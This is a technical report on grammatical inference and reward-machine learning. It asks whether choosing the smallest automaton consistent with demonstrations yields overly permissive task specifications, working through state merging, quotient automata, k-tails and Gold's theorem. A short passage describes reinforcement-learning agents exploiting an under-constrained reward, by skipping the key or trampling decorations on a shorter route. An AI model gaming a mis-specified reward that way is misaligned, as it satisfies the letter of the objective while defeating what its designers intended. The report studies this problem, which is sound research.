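# Does choosing the smallest automaton make a learned task too permissive?

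## What does it mean to learn a task as the smallest automaton that fits?

A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a sequence of events one at a time and tracks its progress with a fixed number of states. Given recordings of a task, a learning program can try to recover an automaton that separates the sequences that accomplish the task from those that do not. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called grammatical inference, since at least the early 1970s. It now also arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An automaton recovered from experience can specify what earns the reward, and the agent then uses it to train.

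One example is a task with two events, k (take the key) and d (open the door). The task succeeds if d comes after k, whatever else happens before, between or afterwards. The learner sees two demonstrations, kd and kkd; in the second, the demonstrator reached for the key twice. From these, the learner must infer a rule for all the sequences that nobody demonstrated, such as kkkd, dkd or d alone.

### Traces and automata

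An event is one symbol from a finite alphabet, here k or d, and a trace is a finite sequence of events. Even two events yield infinitely many traces, so no finite list can say which to accept and which to reject. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, can accept or reject every trace using a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. For each state and event, a transition gives the next state. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last event. The size of a DFA is usually defined as its number of states. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) also follows this convention.

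A DFA for the key-and-door task needs three states: "no key yet" (the start state), "has key" and "done" (the only accepting state). In "no key yet", k leads to "has key" and d changes nothing. In "has key", d leads to "done" and k changes nothing. Once the machine is in "done", it stays there. It therefore accepts the trace kkd, which ends in "done", and rejects ddk, which ends in "has key".

The accepted language of an automaton A, written L(A), is the set of all traces that A accepts. For the machine just drawn, that is every trace with a k somewhere before a d. It includes dkd, in which someone tries the door before the key and then does both in the right order. A stricter version of the task might reject any trace with a d before the first k. This rule, "no door before the key", is a constraint, meaning a requirement that rules traces out. To enforce it, the machine would need another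 state, called a dead state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance.

An automaton is consistent with the data if it accepts every trace labeled a success (a positive example) and rejects every trace labeled a failure (a negative example). Consistency can be a very weak requirement. The machine above is consistent with kd and kkd, but so is a one-state machine that accepts every trace, since the data contain no failures. In *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, Heule and Verwer give the field's usual goal as finding a smallest DFA consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. They say "a" smallest because there may be several, with different languages.

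A learner that looks for the smallest consistent DFA uses state count to choose a language. Textbook minimisation, by contrast, removes redundant states from a given automaton without changing its language.

### Reward machines

A DFA delivers one verdict, at the end of the trace. A reward machine, the device that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe, delivers a reward at every step. In its general form each state supplies a whole reward function. In the simple form, which Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use, the output is just a number, and the device is a Mealy machine, a kind of automaton with outputs on its transitions. In state v, on reading an event e, it emits the reward σ(v, e) and moves to the state δ(v, e). (In the published definitions the input is a set of events,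 because several can happen at once. With one event per step the difference disappears.)

The key-and-door task can keep the same three states. The transition from "has key" to "done" emits a reward of 1, and every other transition emits 0. On kkd the machine emits 0, 0, 1, and on kdd it emits 0, 1, 0. For pass-or-fail tasks like this one, the traces on which the machine has emitted a 1 serve as the accepted language.

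A reward machine gives an output at every step, so a recording contains more than a final label. If a DFA learner receives kkd with the label "success", it has no information about whether k or kk alone would succeed. A reward machine learner also receives the zeros, which are evidence that taking the key earns nothing by itself. Rewards can also come in different amounts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) use a mining task in which an agent fetches equipment, digs up ore and carries it to market. Their deterministic version gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, a difference that acceptance and rejection cannot express. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) add that each transition can count as a subtask, so the machine also shows the agent how to divide the task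 and what order to do the parts in.

In both kinds of machine, states serve as memory. The key-and-door machine needs separate states for "no key yet" and "has key" because the same event, d, has different consequences in each. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that one state is enough for any reward that depends only on the current step. The number of states is therefore roughly the number of kinds of history the machine distinguishes.

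### Why learners look for few states

Any finite set of recordings has a consistent DFA as long as no trace carries two different labels. The prefix tree is one such DFA and is easy to build. It has one state for each prefix of the observed traces. For kd and kkd, the states are the empty trace, k, kk, kd and kkd, and the tree accepts only the last two. It has no transition for the third k in kkkd. Merrill's convention treats this as a rejection, while Oliveira and Silva (2001), in *Efficient Algorithms for the Inference of Minimum Size DFAs*, leave the output undefined. Under either convention, the tree stores the demonstrations without generalising beyond them. More data do not help, because a prefix tree recognises only finitely many strings, as Soubki and Heinz (2023) point out in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*.

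So the learner looks for a smaller automaton, and the usual justification is Occam's razor. Heule and Verwer argue that a smaller DFA is a simpler explanation of the examples, and therefore a better and more likely one. Merrill is more cautious and hopes that the smallest machine generalises. The search for the smallest machine is NP-complete. Pitt and Warmuth proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that even finding one close to the smallest size is intractable unless P = NP, so many practical learners settle for a small machine that may not be the smallest.

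A formal argument supports preferring the smallest automaton. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (2009) cites the result that DFAs with n states have a VC dimension of order n log n. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of traces that these DFAs can label in every possible way. When it is small compared with the sample, a DFA is unlikely to fit the sample by luck, so a small DFA that agrees with many labelled traces will, with high probability, make few mistakes on new traces from the same source.

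That guarantee bounds the number of mistakes, and accepting a failure counts the same as rejecting a success. If the source produces only successes, a machine that accepts everything makes no mistakes.

Every regular language (a language that some DFA accepts) has a critical length such that, if all traces up to that length are labelled, the smallest consistent DFA is the correct one. For the key-and-door task, three events are enough. There are fifteen traces of length three or less, including the empty one, and when all of them are labelled, the machine described above is the only smallest one that fits. Two demonstrations provide much less information, so if choosing the smallest automaton causes a problem, the missing labels must be the reason.

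Oliveira and Silva want the exact minimum automaton precisely where data are scarce. In their application, circuit design, an engineer draws a few waveforms showing how, say, a memory controller should respond to a read request, and a program derives the controller. The tree-shaped machine built from the waveforms is of little use, since it cannot respond to any situation that departs from them. The smallest machine reproduces the waveforms and, in their example, also captures the protocol the engineer had in mind. But they add that the method becomes reliable only over several rounds, with the engineer supplying further detail each time. The engineer knows the intended behaviour and can therefore object when the machine gets it wrong.

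Methods for learning reward machines also look for the smallest automaton that fits. ISA, the method Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) present in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, learns a close relative of the reward machine with one accepting and one rejecting state. It starts with those two and an initial state, and adds another only when no automaton of the current size fits the traces seen so far. Xu and colleagues require a minimal machine in their algorithm JIRP and call this an Occam's razor strategy. Corazza and colleagues learn minimal machines for noisy rewards, and say that keeping them minimal speeds up convergence and makes them easier to interpret. The faster convergence makes sense, since the standard training method keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state, but it has no bearing on whether the machine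 describes the right task.

Not every method requires the smallest automaton that fits. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method for agents with unreliable sensors. Prob-IRM balances the machine's simplicity against the number of traces it gets right. It also trains on the unfinished beginnings of traces, labelled as incomplete, partly to prevent overgeneralisation.

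### Permissive and strict

An automaton A is more permissive than B, and B is stricter than A, when L(B) is a proper subset of L(A), meaning that A accepts every trace B accepts and at least one more. For example, a two-state "any-door" machine accepts every trace that contains a d. It is more permissive than the key-and-door machine because it accepts every trace that machine accepts, and also accepts d alone. It is also smaller, because it has no state for the key.

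Many pairs of automata cannot be ordered this way. Inclusion is only a partial order on languages, as *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) notes, so two automata can each accept a trace that the other rejects. For example, a "key-first" machine accepts every trace whose first event is k. Both this machine and the key-and-door machine accept the two demonstrations, but the key-first machine also accepts the trace k alone, which the other rejects, and it rejects dkd, which the other accepts.

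When neither machine's language contains the other's, one can compare the share of traces of a given length that each machine accepts. The answer may depend on the length, so calling one machine "looser" means little unless the length is specified. For example, the key-and-door machine accepts one of the four traces with two events, while the key-first machine accepts two. With three events, each accepts four of eight. With four events the order reverses, and the key-and-door machine accepts eleven of sixteen while the key-first machine accepts eight.

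This report examines the claim that choosing the smallest automaton consistent with the data tends to produce objectives that are too permissive, because this automaton accepts event orders nobody observed and drops constraints the data never violated.

If the automaton only sorts recordings, excess permissiveness may do little harm, since it only occasionally lets a wrong trace through. But an agent that optimises the automaton's reward will usually look for the shortest accepted trace, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. Suppose the any-door machine supplies the reward, the door can be kicked open, and it is three steps away, or eight with the detour for the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.73 by the short route and 0.43 by the long one. Training then steers the agent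 away from the key, although every demonstrator took it.

An office task from Toro Icarte and colleagues could go wrong in the same way. Their machine gives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office and ends the episode without reward if the agent steps on a decoration and breaks it. A machine without the second rule would give the full reward even if the agent broke decorations on the way, so an agent would step on them whenever that route was shorter. A machine that is too strict has the opposite fault of withholding reward for legitimate successes. The agent then learns a needlessly narrow way of doing the task, or fails to learn it. This fault is probably easier to notice.

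How much a missing constraint matters also depends on the environment. Xu and colleagues observe that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, differing only on traces that cannot occur in the environment. If the door is locked, d never comes before the first k, so the any-door machine gives a reward exactly when the key-and-door machine does.

Even so, the agent may need a state that the smaller machine leaves out. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the toilet and one for after. It predicts every reward correctly but doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so an agent that perceives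 only the room it is in cannot tell whether the locked room will open. Wu and colleagues still search for the smallest reward machine, but they add a second automaton, also as small as possible, that predicts what the agent will observe next.

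## Why does merging states admit event orders that were never observed?

Many learners build a small automaton by shrinking the prefix tree. They merge two states into one that keeps the transitions of both, and repeat until any further merge would contradict the data. Each merge assumes that two different histories allow the same continuations. If that assumption is wrong, the automaton accepts traces that begin like one recording and end like another.

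### Two recordings, crossed

Lo, Mariani and Pezzè (2009), in *Automatic Steering of Behavioral Model Inference*, give an example from software. A program opens a file, does some work and closes the file, or it opens a network connection, does the same work and closes the connection. With the work cut down to a single event, the two recordings are:

- openFile, doX, closeFile
- openConn, doX, closeConn

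The prefix tree has seven states. From the start state 0, openFile leads to state 1, then doX leads from 1 to 2 and closeFile from 2 to 3. Also from 0, openConn leads to 4, then doX leads from 4 to 5 and closeConn from 5 to 6. States 3 and 6 are accepting, so the tree accepts only the two recordings.

Suppose the learner merges 3 and 6. Both are accepting and no transition leaves either of them, so the machine now has six states and still accepts only the two recordings. Next it merges 2 and 5. The pooled state has one transition for closeFile and another for closeConn, and it keeps no record of which opening event came before. The machine has five states and accepts two new traces:

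- openFile, doX, closeConn
- openConn, doX, closeFile

In each of them, the program leaves one thing open and tries to close another that it never opened. If the learner now also merges states 1 and 4, the automaton shrinks to four states and its language stays the same. Only one of the three merges made the automaton too permissive, although each removed exactly one state.

### The quotient and the inclusion theorem

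The general construction is the quotient automaton. Take an automaton A and a partition π of its states, that is, a division of the states into non-overlapping blocks. Dupont and Miclet (1998), in *Inférence grammaticale régulière*, define the quotient A/π by these rules:

- The states of A/π are the blocks, and the start state is the block that contains the start state of A.
- A block is accepting if at least one of its members is accepting.
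- An event leads from block B to block B′ if it leads from some member of B to some member of B′.

The quotient therefore keeps every old transition. It can be nondeterministic, meaning one event may lead from a block to several blocks. Such an automaton accepts a trace if at least one path for that trace ends in an accepting state.

**Inclusion theorem.** For every automaton A and every partition π of its states, L(A) ⊆ L(A/π).

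*Proof.* Suppose A accepts the trace e₁e₂…eₙ. Then A has a path q₀, q₁, …, qₙ from the start state to an accepting state, in which each eᵢ leads from qᵢ₋₁ to qᵢ. Write [q] for the block that contains q. By the rule for transitions, eᵢ leads from [qᵢ₋₁] to [qᵢ], so [q₀], [q₁], …, [qₙ] is a path in A/π. It begins in the start block, and it ends in an accepting block because qₙ is accepting. So A/π accepts the trace. ∎

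Dupont and Miclet credit the result to Fu and Booth (1975) and state it for any two partitions where one is coarser than the other. This version follows because a quotient of a quotient is also a quotient. Each merge in a sequence therefore produces a language that contains the previous one.

The argument does not hold in reverse, because a path through the quotient can enter a block at one state and leave from another. For example, the trace openFile, doX, closeConn enters the block {2, 5} at state 2 and leaves from state 5.

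A state's future is the set of continuations that lead from it to acceptance. When A is deterministic and every state is reachable, the language grows if and only if some block contains two states with different futures. If states p and q share a block, trace v leads to q, and w leads to acceptance from p but not from q, then A rejects v followed by w, but the quotient accepts it. Textbook minimisation merges only states with equal futures, like 3 and 6 above. To produce a smaller automaton than minimisation does, a learner has to merge states with different futures, which makes some unrecorded trace acceptable.

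The theorem also implies that if every trace that A/π accepts satisfies a constraint, so does every trace that A accepts. Merging can therefore break a constraint, but it can never introduce a new one or restore one that an earlier merge broke.

The same theorem also guarantees that merging never loses a recorded run. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) prove the inclusion for this reason in *Automata from Agent Traces*, where they build automata from the recorded steps of agents based on language models. A later step in their method deletes most transitions seen only once, and this can lose some recorded runs. They also want the extra traces, because without them the automaton could not follow a run that wasn't in the recordings.

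### Loops

The crossed machine accepts four traces, but a single merge can also make a finite language infinite. In the prefix tree for the demonstrations kd and kkd, for example, merging the states k and kk turns the transition between them into a loop. Two transitions on d now leave the merged state, so the learner also merges their targets, kd and kkd. The resulting automaton has three states and accepts one or more k's followed by d.

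If the start state joins the pooled state, two states remain and the machine accepts d after any number of k's, including zero, so d alone now counts as a success. One more merge leaves a single state that accepts every trace.

A loop appears whenever a merge joins a state to one of its own ancestors in the tree, and the machine can then go round it any number of times or not at all. Cho and colleagues' agent example has the events user, search, edit, search, execute. Their method merges all states that follow the same event, so the two states after "search" become one. The agent may now repeat search and edit indefinitely. It may also go from user to search to execute, without the edit that the recorded agent made in between. (On the file example, this rule merges states 2 and 5 straight away, because both follow doX.)

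Even so, the superset can be narrow. Across twelve public datasets, Cho and colleagues' automata have between 7 and 43 states. On the datasets where they tested rejection, the automata reject every random trace and at least 99.9% of traces made by shuffling real ones. Such an automaton forbids any pair of neighbouring events that no recording contains, and a shuffle nearly always produces such a pair. It is much worse at rejecting errors like the crossed traces, in which every neighbouring pair occurs in some recording.

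### Merges that force other merges

Merging kd with kkd was not a free choice, since it was the learner's way of keeping the machine deterministic. Forced merges of this kind can add traces of their own. Dupont and Miclet work through the smallest interesting case, a single recording aaa. Its prefix tree has states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a row, and only 3 is accepting. There are seven deterministic machines that merging can produce from it, counting the tree itself:

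| Blocks with more than one state | States left | Number of a's in an accepted trace |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | exactly 3 |
| {0, 3} | 3 | any multiple of 3, including 0 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | any odd number |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 2 or more |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 2 | any odd number |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 1 or more |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 1 | any number |

The table omits the merge of states 1 and 2 because the merged state would have two transitions on a, one back to itself and one to state 3. This nondeterministic machine accepts two or more a's. A standard conversion gives a DFA with exactly that language. Here the DFA has three states, but in general the converted machine can be exponentially larger (Cornuéjols and Sebag, 2007, *A Note on Phase Transitions and Computational Pitfalls of Learning from Sequences*). State-merging learners avoid this growth by merging the targets of the two transitions instead,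 so state 3 joins the merged state and makes it accepting. The resulting machine has two states, one fewer than the converted DFA, but it also accepts a single a, which is another unobserved trace.

Merging two states can force further merges. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call these implied merges and show a six-state tree for the recordings xxx, xxy and y. Merging the start state with the state after x forces three more merges, leaving a two-state machine that can read any number of x's followed by at most one y. The first merge determines which others follow. Coste and Fredouille (2003), in *Unambiguous Automata Inference by Means of State-Merging Methods*, show that the forced merges produce the same DFA in any order and include only the merges that determinism requires.

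Cornuéjols and Sebag measured the effect on a larger scale. They built fifty prefix trees of about 1,150 states each, using 200 random strings per tree. From each tree they followed twenty random sequences of merges down to a single state, restoring determinism after each merge, and recorded what share of random test strings each automaton accepted. In one typical setting the share jumped from about 13% to 54%, and no automaton had between 180 and 420 states. When they left out the extra merges that restore determinism, the gap disappeared. The jump means that a learner may have no moderately general DFA to stop at. The 54% is not an estimate of what a real learner would produce, because real learners choose their merges more carefully and use negative examples to rule some out.

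A negative example can stop a cascade of merges. In an example from Soubki and Heinz, aa and b are successes and ba is a failure. If the learner merges the state after a with the state after b, it must also merge the state after aa with the state after ba. But the state after aa is accepting and the state after ba is rejecting, so the learner abandons the original merge. Without the recorded failure, the merge would go through and the machine would accept ba.

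RPNI, a standard algorithm that appears in both papers, merges two states unless doing so leads to such a conflict. If the data contain no failures, it merges the entire tree into one state.

### The k-tails rule

Some learners don't need failures to keep states apart, because they merge only states that resemble each other. A popular rule of this kind is k-tails, which Biermann and Feldman proposed in 1972. (Here k is a number, not the key.) Lo and colleagues define a state's k-future as the set of all sequences of up to k events that the automaton can read from that state. The learner merges states whose k-futures are equal, usually with k between 2 and 4.

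In the file example with k = 1, states 1 and 4 have the same k-future, doX, and merging them is enough to make the automaton accept traces that open one resource and close the other. With k = 2, the k-futures include the closing events, so the learner keeps the two states separate. A longer run of shared events brings the problem back. To match each closing event to the right opening event, the automaton needs separate states for the file and the connection throughout the shared events. But if the two recordings share m events between opening and closing, the states just after the opening events have the same k-futures whenever k is m or less.

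Lo and colleagues show this with two sessions of a program that talks to a file server. One session opens with an upload event and the other with a delete event. Both then initialise a library, connect and log in. After that, the upload session stores a file, the delete session deletes one, and both log out and disconnect. With k = 2, the learner merges the two states that follow the opening events, and also merges the two states one step later. The machine then accepts a session that opens with an upload event and later deletes a file. In tests on a model of the whole client, only about 17% of the behaviour the k-tails machine generated was correct.

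In this pair k = 4 would be enough, because the sessions differ at the fourth event after the opening one. A longer shared stretch would require a larger k, which makes merges rarer. With k = 10, states merge only if all their continuations up to ten events agree. That rarely happens unless the recordings are nearly complete, so the learner usually merges almost nothing and generalises no better than the prefix tree.

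Lo and colleagues' remedy is to search the recordings for rules that hold without exception, such as "a file deletion comes only after an opening delete event", and to reject any merge that breaks one. The prefix tree accepts only the recordings, so it satisfies all these rules, and any violation must come from a merge.

### Why fewer states need not mean a larger language

The inclusion theorem only compares an automaton with its own quotients, so it does not show that the smallest automaton is the most permissive. It does not apply to two machines that a learner reaches by different merges, or to a machine that merging cannot reach. Applied to the prefix tree, the theorem is nearly trivial, because it implies only that every quotient accepts the demonstrations, which any consistent automaton does by definition.

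Merging can reach the right machine only if the recordings exercise all of it. A set of successes is structurally complete for an automaton if accepting them uses every transition and at least one success ends in each accepting state. Dupont and Miclet prove that if the successes are structurally complete for the smallest DFA of the true language, that DFA is a quotient of the prefix tree. They also give an example of a sample that isn't structurally complete, in which the true language consists of a and ab but the only recorded trace is ab. Unless the start state is involved, the state after a can become accepting only by merging with the state after ab. That merge creates a loop on b, so the machine also accepts abb, abbb and so on.

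The demonstrations kd and kkd fall short in the same way. They never use the key-and-door machine's transition for trying the door before taking the key, or any transition after "done". In their prefix tree, every d leads to an accepting state, so any quotient that can read d from its start block accepts d alone. Merging can produce a machine that rejects every trace beginning with d, or one that needs no key, but not one that allows an early try at the door and still requires the key. The single demonstration dkkdkd would use every transition, and merging could then produce the correct machine.

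Even when merging can reach the right machine, it can usually reach others that fit the data equally well. Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994), in *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, introduced the border set to describe where generalisation has to stop. It consists of the most general quotients that reject every negative example, so any further merge would make each of them accept at least one.

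Suppose aaa is a success and aa a failure. The border set then contains two machines from the table: the three-state one, which accepts strings whose length is a multiple of three, and the two-state one, which accepts strings of odd length. Merging any more states in either machine would make it accept aa. Neither language contains the other, since only the three-state machine accepts six a's and only the two-state machine accepts a single a. Dupont and Miclet explain that a border set can hold several distinct languages because automata are ordered by which merges lead from one to another, not by their languages.

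The smallest consistent deterministic quotient always lies on the border, because any further permissible merge would produce a smaller one. A learner that finds this quotient has therefore generalised as far as it can along one sequence of merges, but it has not compared the languages that different sequences lead to.

Coste and Fredouille distinguish learners that use failures only to block merges from learners that also generalise from them. The second kind adds the failures to the tree, with rejecting states at their ends, and merges those states as well. The proof of the inclusion theorem also holds with "rejecting" in place of "accepting", so each merge can also enlarge the set of traces that the machine classifies as failures. As the classified sets grow, the set of traces that the machine leaves unclassified shrinks. If the learner treats unclassified traces as rejected, as Merrill's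 convention does for missing transitions, merging can still only make the machine more permissive, but if it treats them as accepted, merging can make the machine stricter.

Even when the data contain no failures, a machine with fewer states can accept fewer traces than a larger one. In the table, the two-state machine for odd numbers of a's accepts three of the seven traces with at most six a's, while the three-state machine for two or more a's accepts five. Both machines are quotients of the same tree, built from a single recording.

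## Why are constraints that the data never violate the first to be lost?

By the inclusion theorem, merging states can break a constraint but never restore one. Some learners instead search directly for the smallest DFA that fits the data. They also lose constraints, because enforcing a constraint usually takes extra states, and these learners add states only if the data contain traces that every smaller machine would get wrong.

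### The key-and-door task, one label at a time

The strict version of the task allows no d before the first k. The DFAs in this section are complete, meaning every state has a transition for every event. They can therefore reject a trace only by ending in a non-accepting state.

If kd and kkd are labeled as successes and no other traces are labeled, the smallest machine that fits the data has one state and accepts every trace, even the empty trace ε. The only other one-state machine rejects everything, so it doesn't fit. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) places the accept-everything machine at one end of a spectrum and the machine that accepts only the recordings at the other, and neither offers any insight into the data.

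If each recording stops at the moment of success, the learner can label ε, k and kk as unfinished, which for a DFA means rejected. One state can't both reject k and accept kd, so the machine needs at least two. In any two-state machine that fits, ε and k both end in the single rejecting state, so k loops there. Because kd succeeds, d must lead from that state to the accepting one. The rejecting state is also the start state, so the machine accepts d without a preceding k. Only the two transitions out of the accepting state are free, which leaves four smallest machines, none of which requires the key. One is the any-door machine, and another accepts every trace that ends in d.

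Adding d as a failure forces a third state. The start state must now differ from the state after k, because d fails from the first and succeeds from the second, and the state after kd must differ from both because it accepts. Eighteen three-state machines fit these labels, and all accept dkd. After the failed d, the machine must be in one of its two rejecting states, the start state or the state after k. The machine accepts kd from the start state because kd is a success, and from the state after k because kkd is a success.

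For the lenient version of the task, accepting dkd is correct, and the key-and-door machine is one of the eighteen. For the strict version it is an error, and adding dkd as a failure forces a fourth state. The four prefixes ε, k, d and kd must now all lead to different states:

| Prefixes | Add to both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ε and k | d | d fails, kd succeeds |
| ε and d | kd | kd succeeds, dkd fails |
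| k and d | kd | kkd succeeds, dkd fails |
| kd and any of the other three | nothing | kd succeeds, the other does not |

Every row pairs a success with a trace that the machine must reject. If the data contain only successes, the table has no rows, and nothing rules out a machine with a single state. Once there are failures, the successes matter too. Without kkd, for example, the third row would disappear and three states would be enough to fit all the remaining labels.

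Even with four states, the learner may not have found the rule. By enumeration, 188 four-state machines fit the labels so far, and only 16 of them reject every trace that begins with d. The others reject dkd but accept at least one other trace that begins with d. Some accept dd, for instance, and some accept dkkd. Adding four more failures to the labels, dk, dd, dkkd and ddkd, makes the state after d a dead state in every four-state machine that fits. The 16 machines that remain differ only in what they allow after the door has opened.

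These labels also become harder to collect. The demonstrations already supply the unfinished prefixes, provided that the recordings stop at success. Someone has to attempt the task without the key to show that d alone fails. The label for dkd requires someone to break the rule and still complete the task, and an observer to mark the result as a failure.

### Counting states with the Myhill–Nerode theorem

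The table applies a general method for proving that a DFA needs many states. *Limitations of Finite Automata* (Poremba and Bun, 2026) calls two strings distinguishable by a language if some continuation, possibly empty, puts exactly one of them in the language. If m strings are pairwise distinguishable, every DFA for the language has at least m states. With fewer, two of the strings would lead to the same state, and the DFA would accept both or reject both after every continuation, including the one on which they should differ.

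Conversely, if no pairwise distinguishable set has more than m strings, some DFA with m states accepts exactly that language. Its states are the classes of strings that no continuation can distinguish. Together, the two results make up the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved around 1958. By this theorem, the smallest DFA for a language has exactly one state for each of these classes.

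A learner has only some of the labels. If the data separate every pair in a set of k prefixes, the learner still needs at least k states, but with partial labels it may need more. Suppose that a is a success, aaa is a failure, and no other trace has a label. The data separate a from aaa directly, and ε from aa because adding one a to each gives a and aaa. No three prefixes are pairwise separated, so the bound is two states. But with a single event, a two-state machine either gives the same verdict on all non-empty traces or alternates between two verdicts, and in both cases a and aaa get the same verdict. The smallest consistent DFA therefore has three states.

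### What a rule costs

The number of states a rule adds depends on what else the machine has to track. Consider n independent rules of the form "bᵢ only after aᵢ", over an alphabet of the 2n events a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. A trace is acceptable if it breaks none of them. The exact DFA has to track which of the aᵢ have occurred, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. It also needs a dead state for traces that have broken a rule, which makes 2ⁿ + 1 states.

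No smaller DFA works. For each set of indices, take a trace that contains exactly the corresponding aᵢ. If two of these sets differ, some index i belongs to only one of them, so appending bᵢ to both traces gives one acceptable trace and one violation. All 2ⁿ traces must therefore lead to different states. They are all acceptable, so none of them can share a state with the trace b₁, which breaks a rule.

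A machine that enforces three rules needs nine states, and one that enforces two needs five, so dropping one rule of three removes four states. Dropping one of ten removes 512, from 1,025 to 513. The machine also accepts more traces when a rule is dropped. With three rules, it accepts 12 of the 36 two-event traces, and without the third rule it accepts 18.

Whether a learner drops a rule depends on the failures in its data. If every recorded failure breaks at least one rule other than the third, a five-state machine that enforces only the first two rules rejects all the failures. It also accepts all the successes, because removing a rule never makes an acceptable trace unacceptable. A learner that looks for the smallest machine consistent with the data will therefore never return the exact nine-state machine. More generally, if m of the n rules are enough to reject every failure, the smallest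 consistent DFA has at most 2ᵐ + 1 states. The same argument applies to any constraint whose removal makes the exact machine smaller. It shows that the learner gets the language wrong, although the errors may differ from those that dropping a rule would cause.

A single recorded violation of a rule is not enough to make the learner keep the whole rule. The argument above separates the nine states using labels for the eight traces of aᵢ events and for each of those traces followed by b₁, b₂ or b₃, a total of 32 labelled traces, 12 of them failures. With ten rules, the same scheme uses 5,120 failures. A better choice of traces might need fewer, but the data must still include violations of a rule in many different circumstances.

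Some rules add no states to the automaton. Suppose that the door and a window both require the same key. A machine that enforces both rules has three states (no key yet, has key, dead), and so does a machine that enforces only the door rule. If the data contain no violation of the window rule, minimizing the number of states favors neither machine.

### Gold's theorem

In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that no number of successful demonstrations is enough on its own to identify every regular language. In his model, a teacher presents traces from an unknown language one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and every trace in the language eventually appears. The learner guesses a language after each trace, and it identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on. To learn a class of languages, it must do this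 for every language in the class and every order of presentation.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) proves a version of Gold's theorem for any class that contains an infinite chain of growing languages and their union. The regular languages are such a class. Let Lₙ contain the traces with one to n k's (key) followed by d (door), so that L₂ consists of kd and kkd. The union of these languages, L∞, contains the traces with any positive number of k's followed by d.

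The teacher can defeat any learner as follows. It presents kd repeatedly until the learner guesses L₁. It then adds kkd and presents the traces of L₂ until the learner guesses L₂, and so on. If the learner eventually guesses each Lₙ, the teacher ends up presenting every trace in L∞ while the learner keeps guessing languages smaller than L∞, so the learner fails on L∞. If at some stage the learner never guesses the current Lₙ, perhaps because it has already settled on L∞, the teacher keeps presenting the traces of Lₙ forever and the learner fails on Lₙ.

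The proof relies on the fact that successes can refute only guesses that are too strict. Such a guess wrongly rejects some success, which the teacher will eventually present. If a guess is too general, it contains the whole true language, so every success is consistent with it and the learner can hold it forever.

Preferring fewer states pushes the learner toward these guesses. The complete DFA for Lₙ has n + 3 states, because it must count the k's, while the DFA for L∞ has four. A learner that chose the smallest machine from this family would settle on L∞ as soon as it saw kkd. If the true language were L₂, the learner would never discover its mistake. If it could choose from all DFAs, it would settle on the one-state machine even sooner.

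Johnson also describes identification by enumeration, a strategy Gold used for his positive results. The learner lists all the candidate languages and always guesses the first one that fits the data. Choosing the smallest consistent DFA is the same strategy, with the list sorted by number of states. Gold showed that a class far larger than the regular languages is identifiable when the teacher presents every possible trace, labeled as belonging to the language or not. These labels eventually rule out any wrong candidate near the front of the list. When the teacher presents only successes, nothing rules out the accept-everything machine at the front of the list, so the learner keeps guessing it.

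In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from successes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, explain that her condition requires every language in the class to have a finite "tell-tale" set of its own traces that no smaller language in the class also contains. The language of all traces has no tell-tale set among the regular languages, because any finite set of traces is itself a regular language. Therefore, no finite number of successes can justify concluding that every trace is allowed, but a smallest-DFA learner concludes this from the first success.

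Charikar and colleagues study a learner that may make several guesses at once and succeeds if one of them is right. If the task either allows everything or forbids a single trace, two guesses are enough. One guess is always that everything is allowed. The other is that the only forbidden trace is the first one, in some fixed order, that has not appeared yet. If the task may forbid either one or two traces, two guesses are not enough. All these languages are regular, so Gold's negative result for regular languages still holds when the learner gets a second guess.

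Checking a machine that someone else has learned is equally hard. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that is given examples of true statements and must decide whether a model's outputs include any false ones. The paper proves that a detector can succeed in the limit for a class of languages if and only if the class is identifiable in the limit. For regular languages, this means that no procedure given only successes can reliably decide whether a set of traces goes beyond the true task. If the detector is also given labelled failures, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages.

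Gold's theorem depends on the class being infinite. *Language Generation* (2025) notes that finite families are trivially identifiable from successes, and there are only finitely many DFAs with at most n states. So if the learner knows a bound on the size of the true machine, successes can in principle be enough. But it has to guess a language-minimal machine, one whose language has no proper subset accepted by another consistent machine within the bound. If it guesses the smallest machine instead, the bound makes no difference, because the one-state machine satisfies every bound.

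### A rule or a habit?

Dropping a regularity that the data never violate is often right. The demonstrations kd and kkd both begin with k, contain exactly one d, end with d, and have no more than two k's. The lenient version of the task requires none of these. A learner that kept all of them would accept only the two demonstrations. To generalise, a learner has to treat some regularities as coincidences, and minimising the number of states is one way to choose which.

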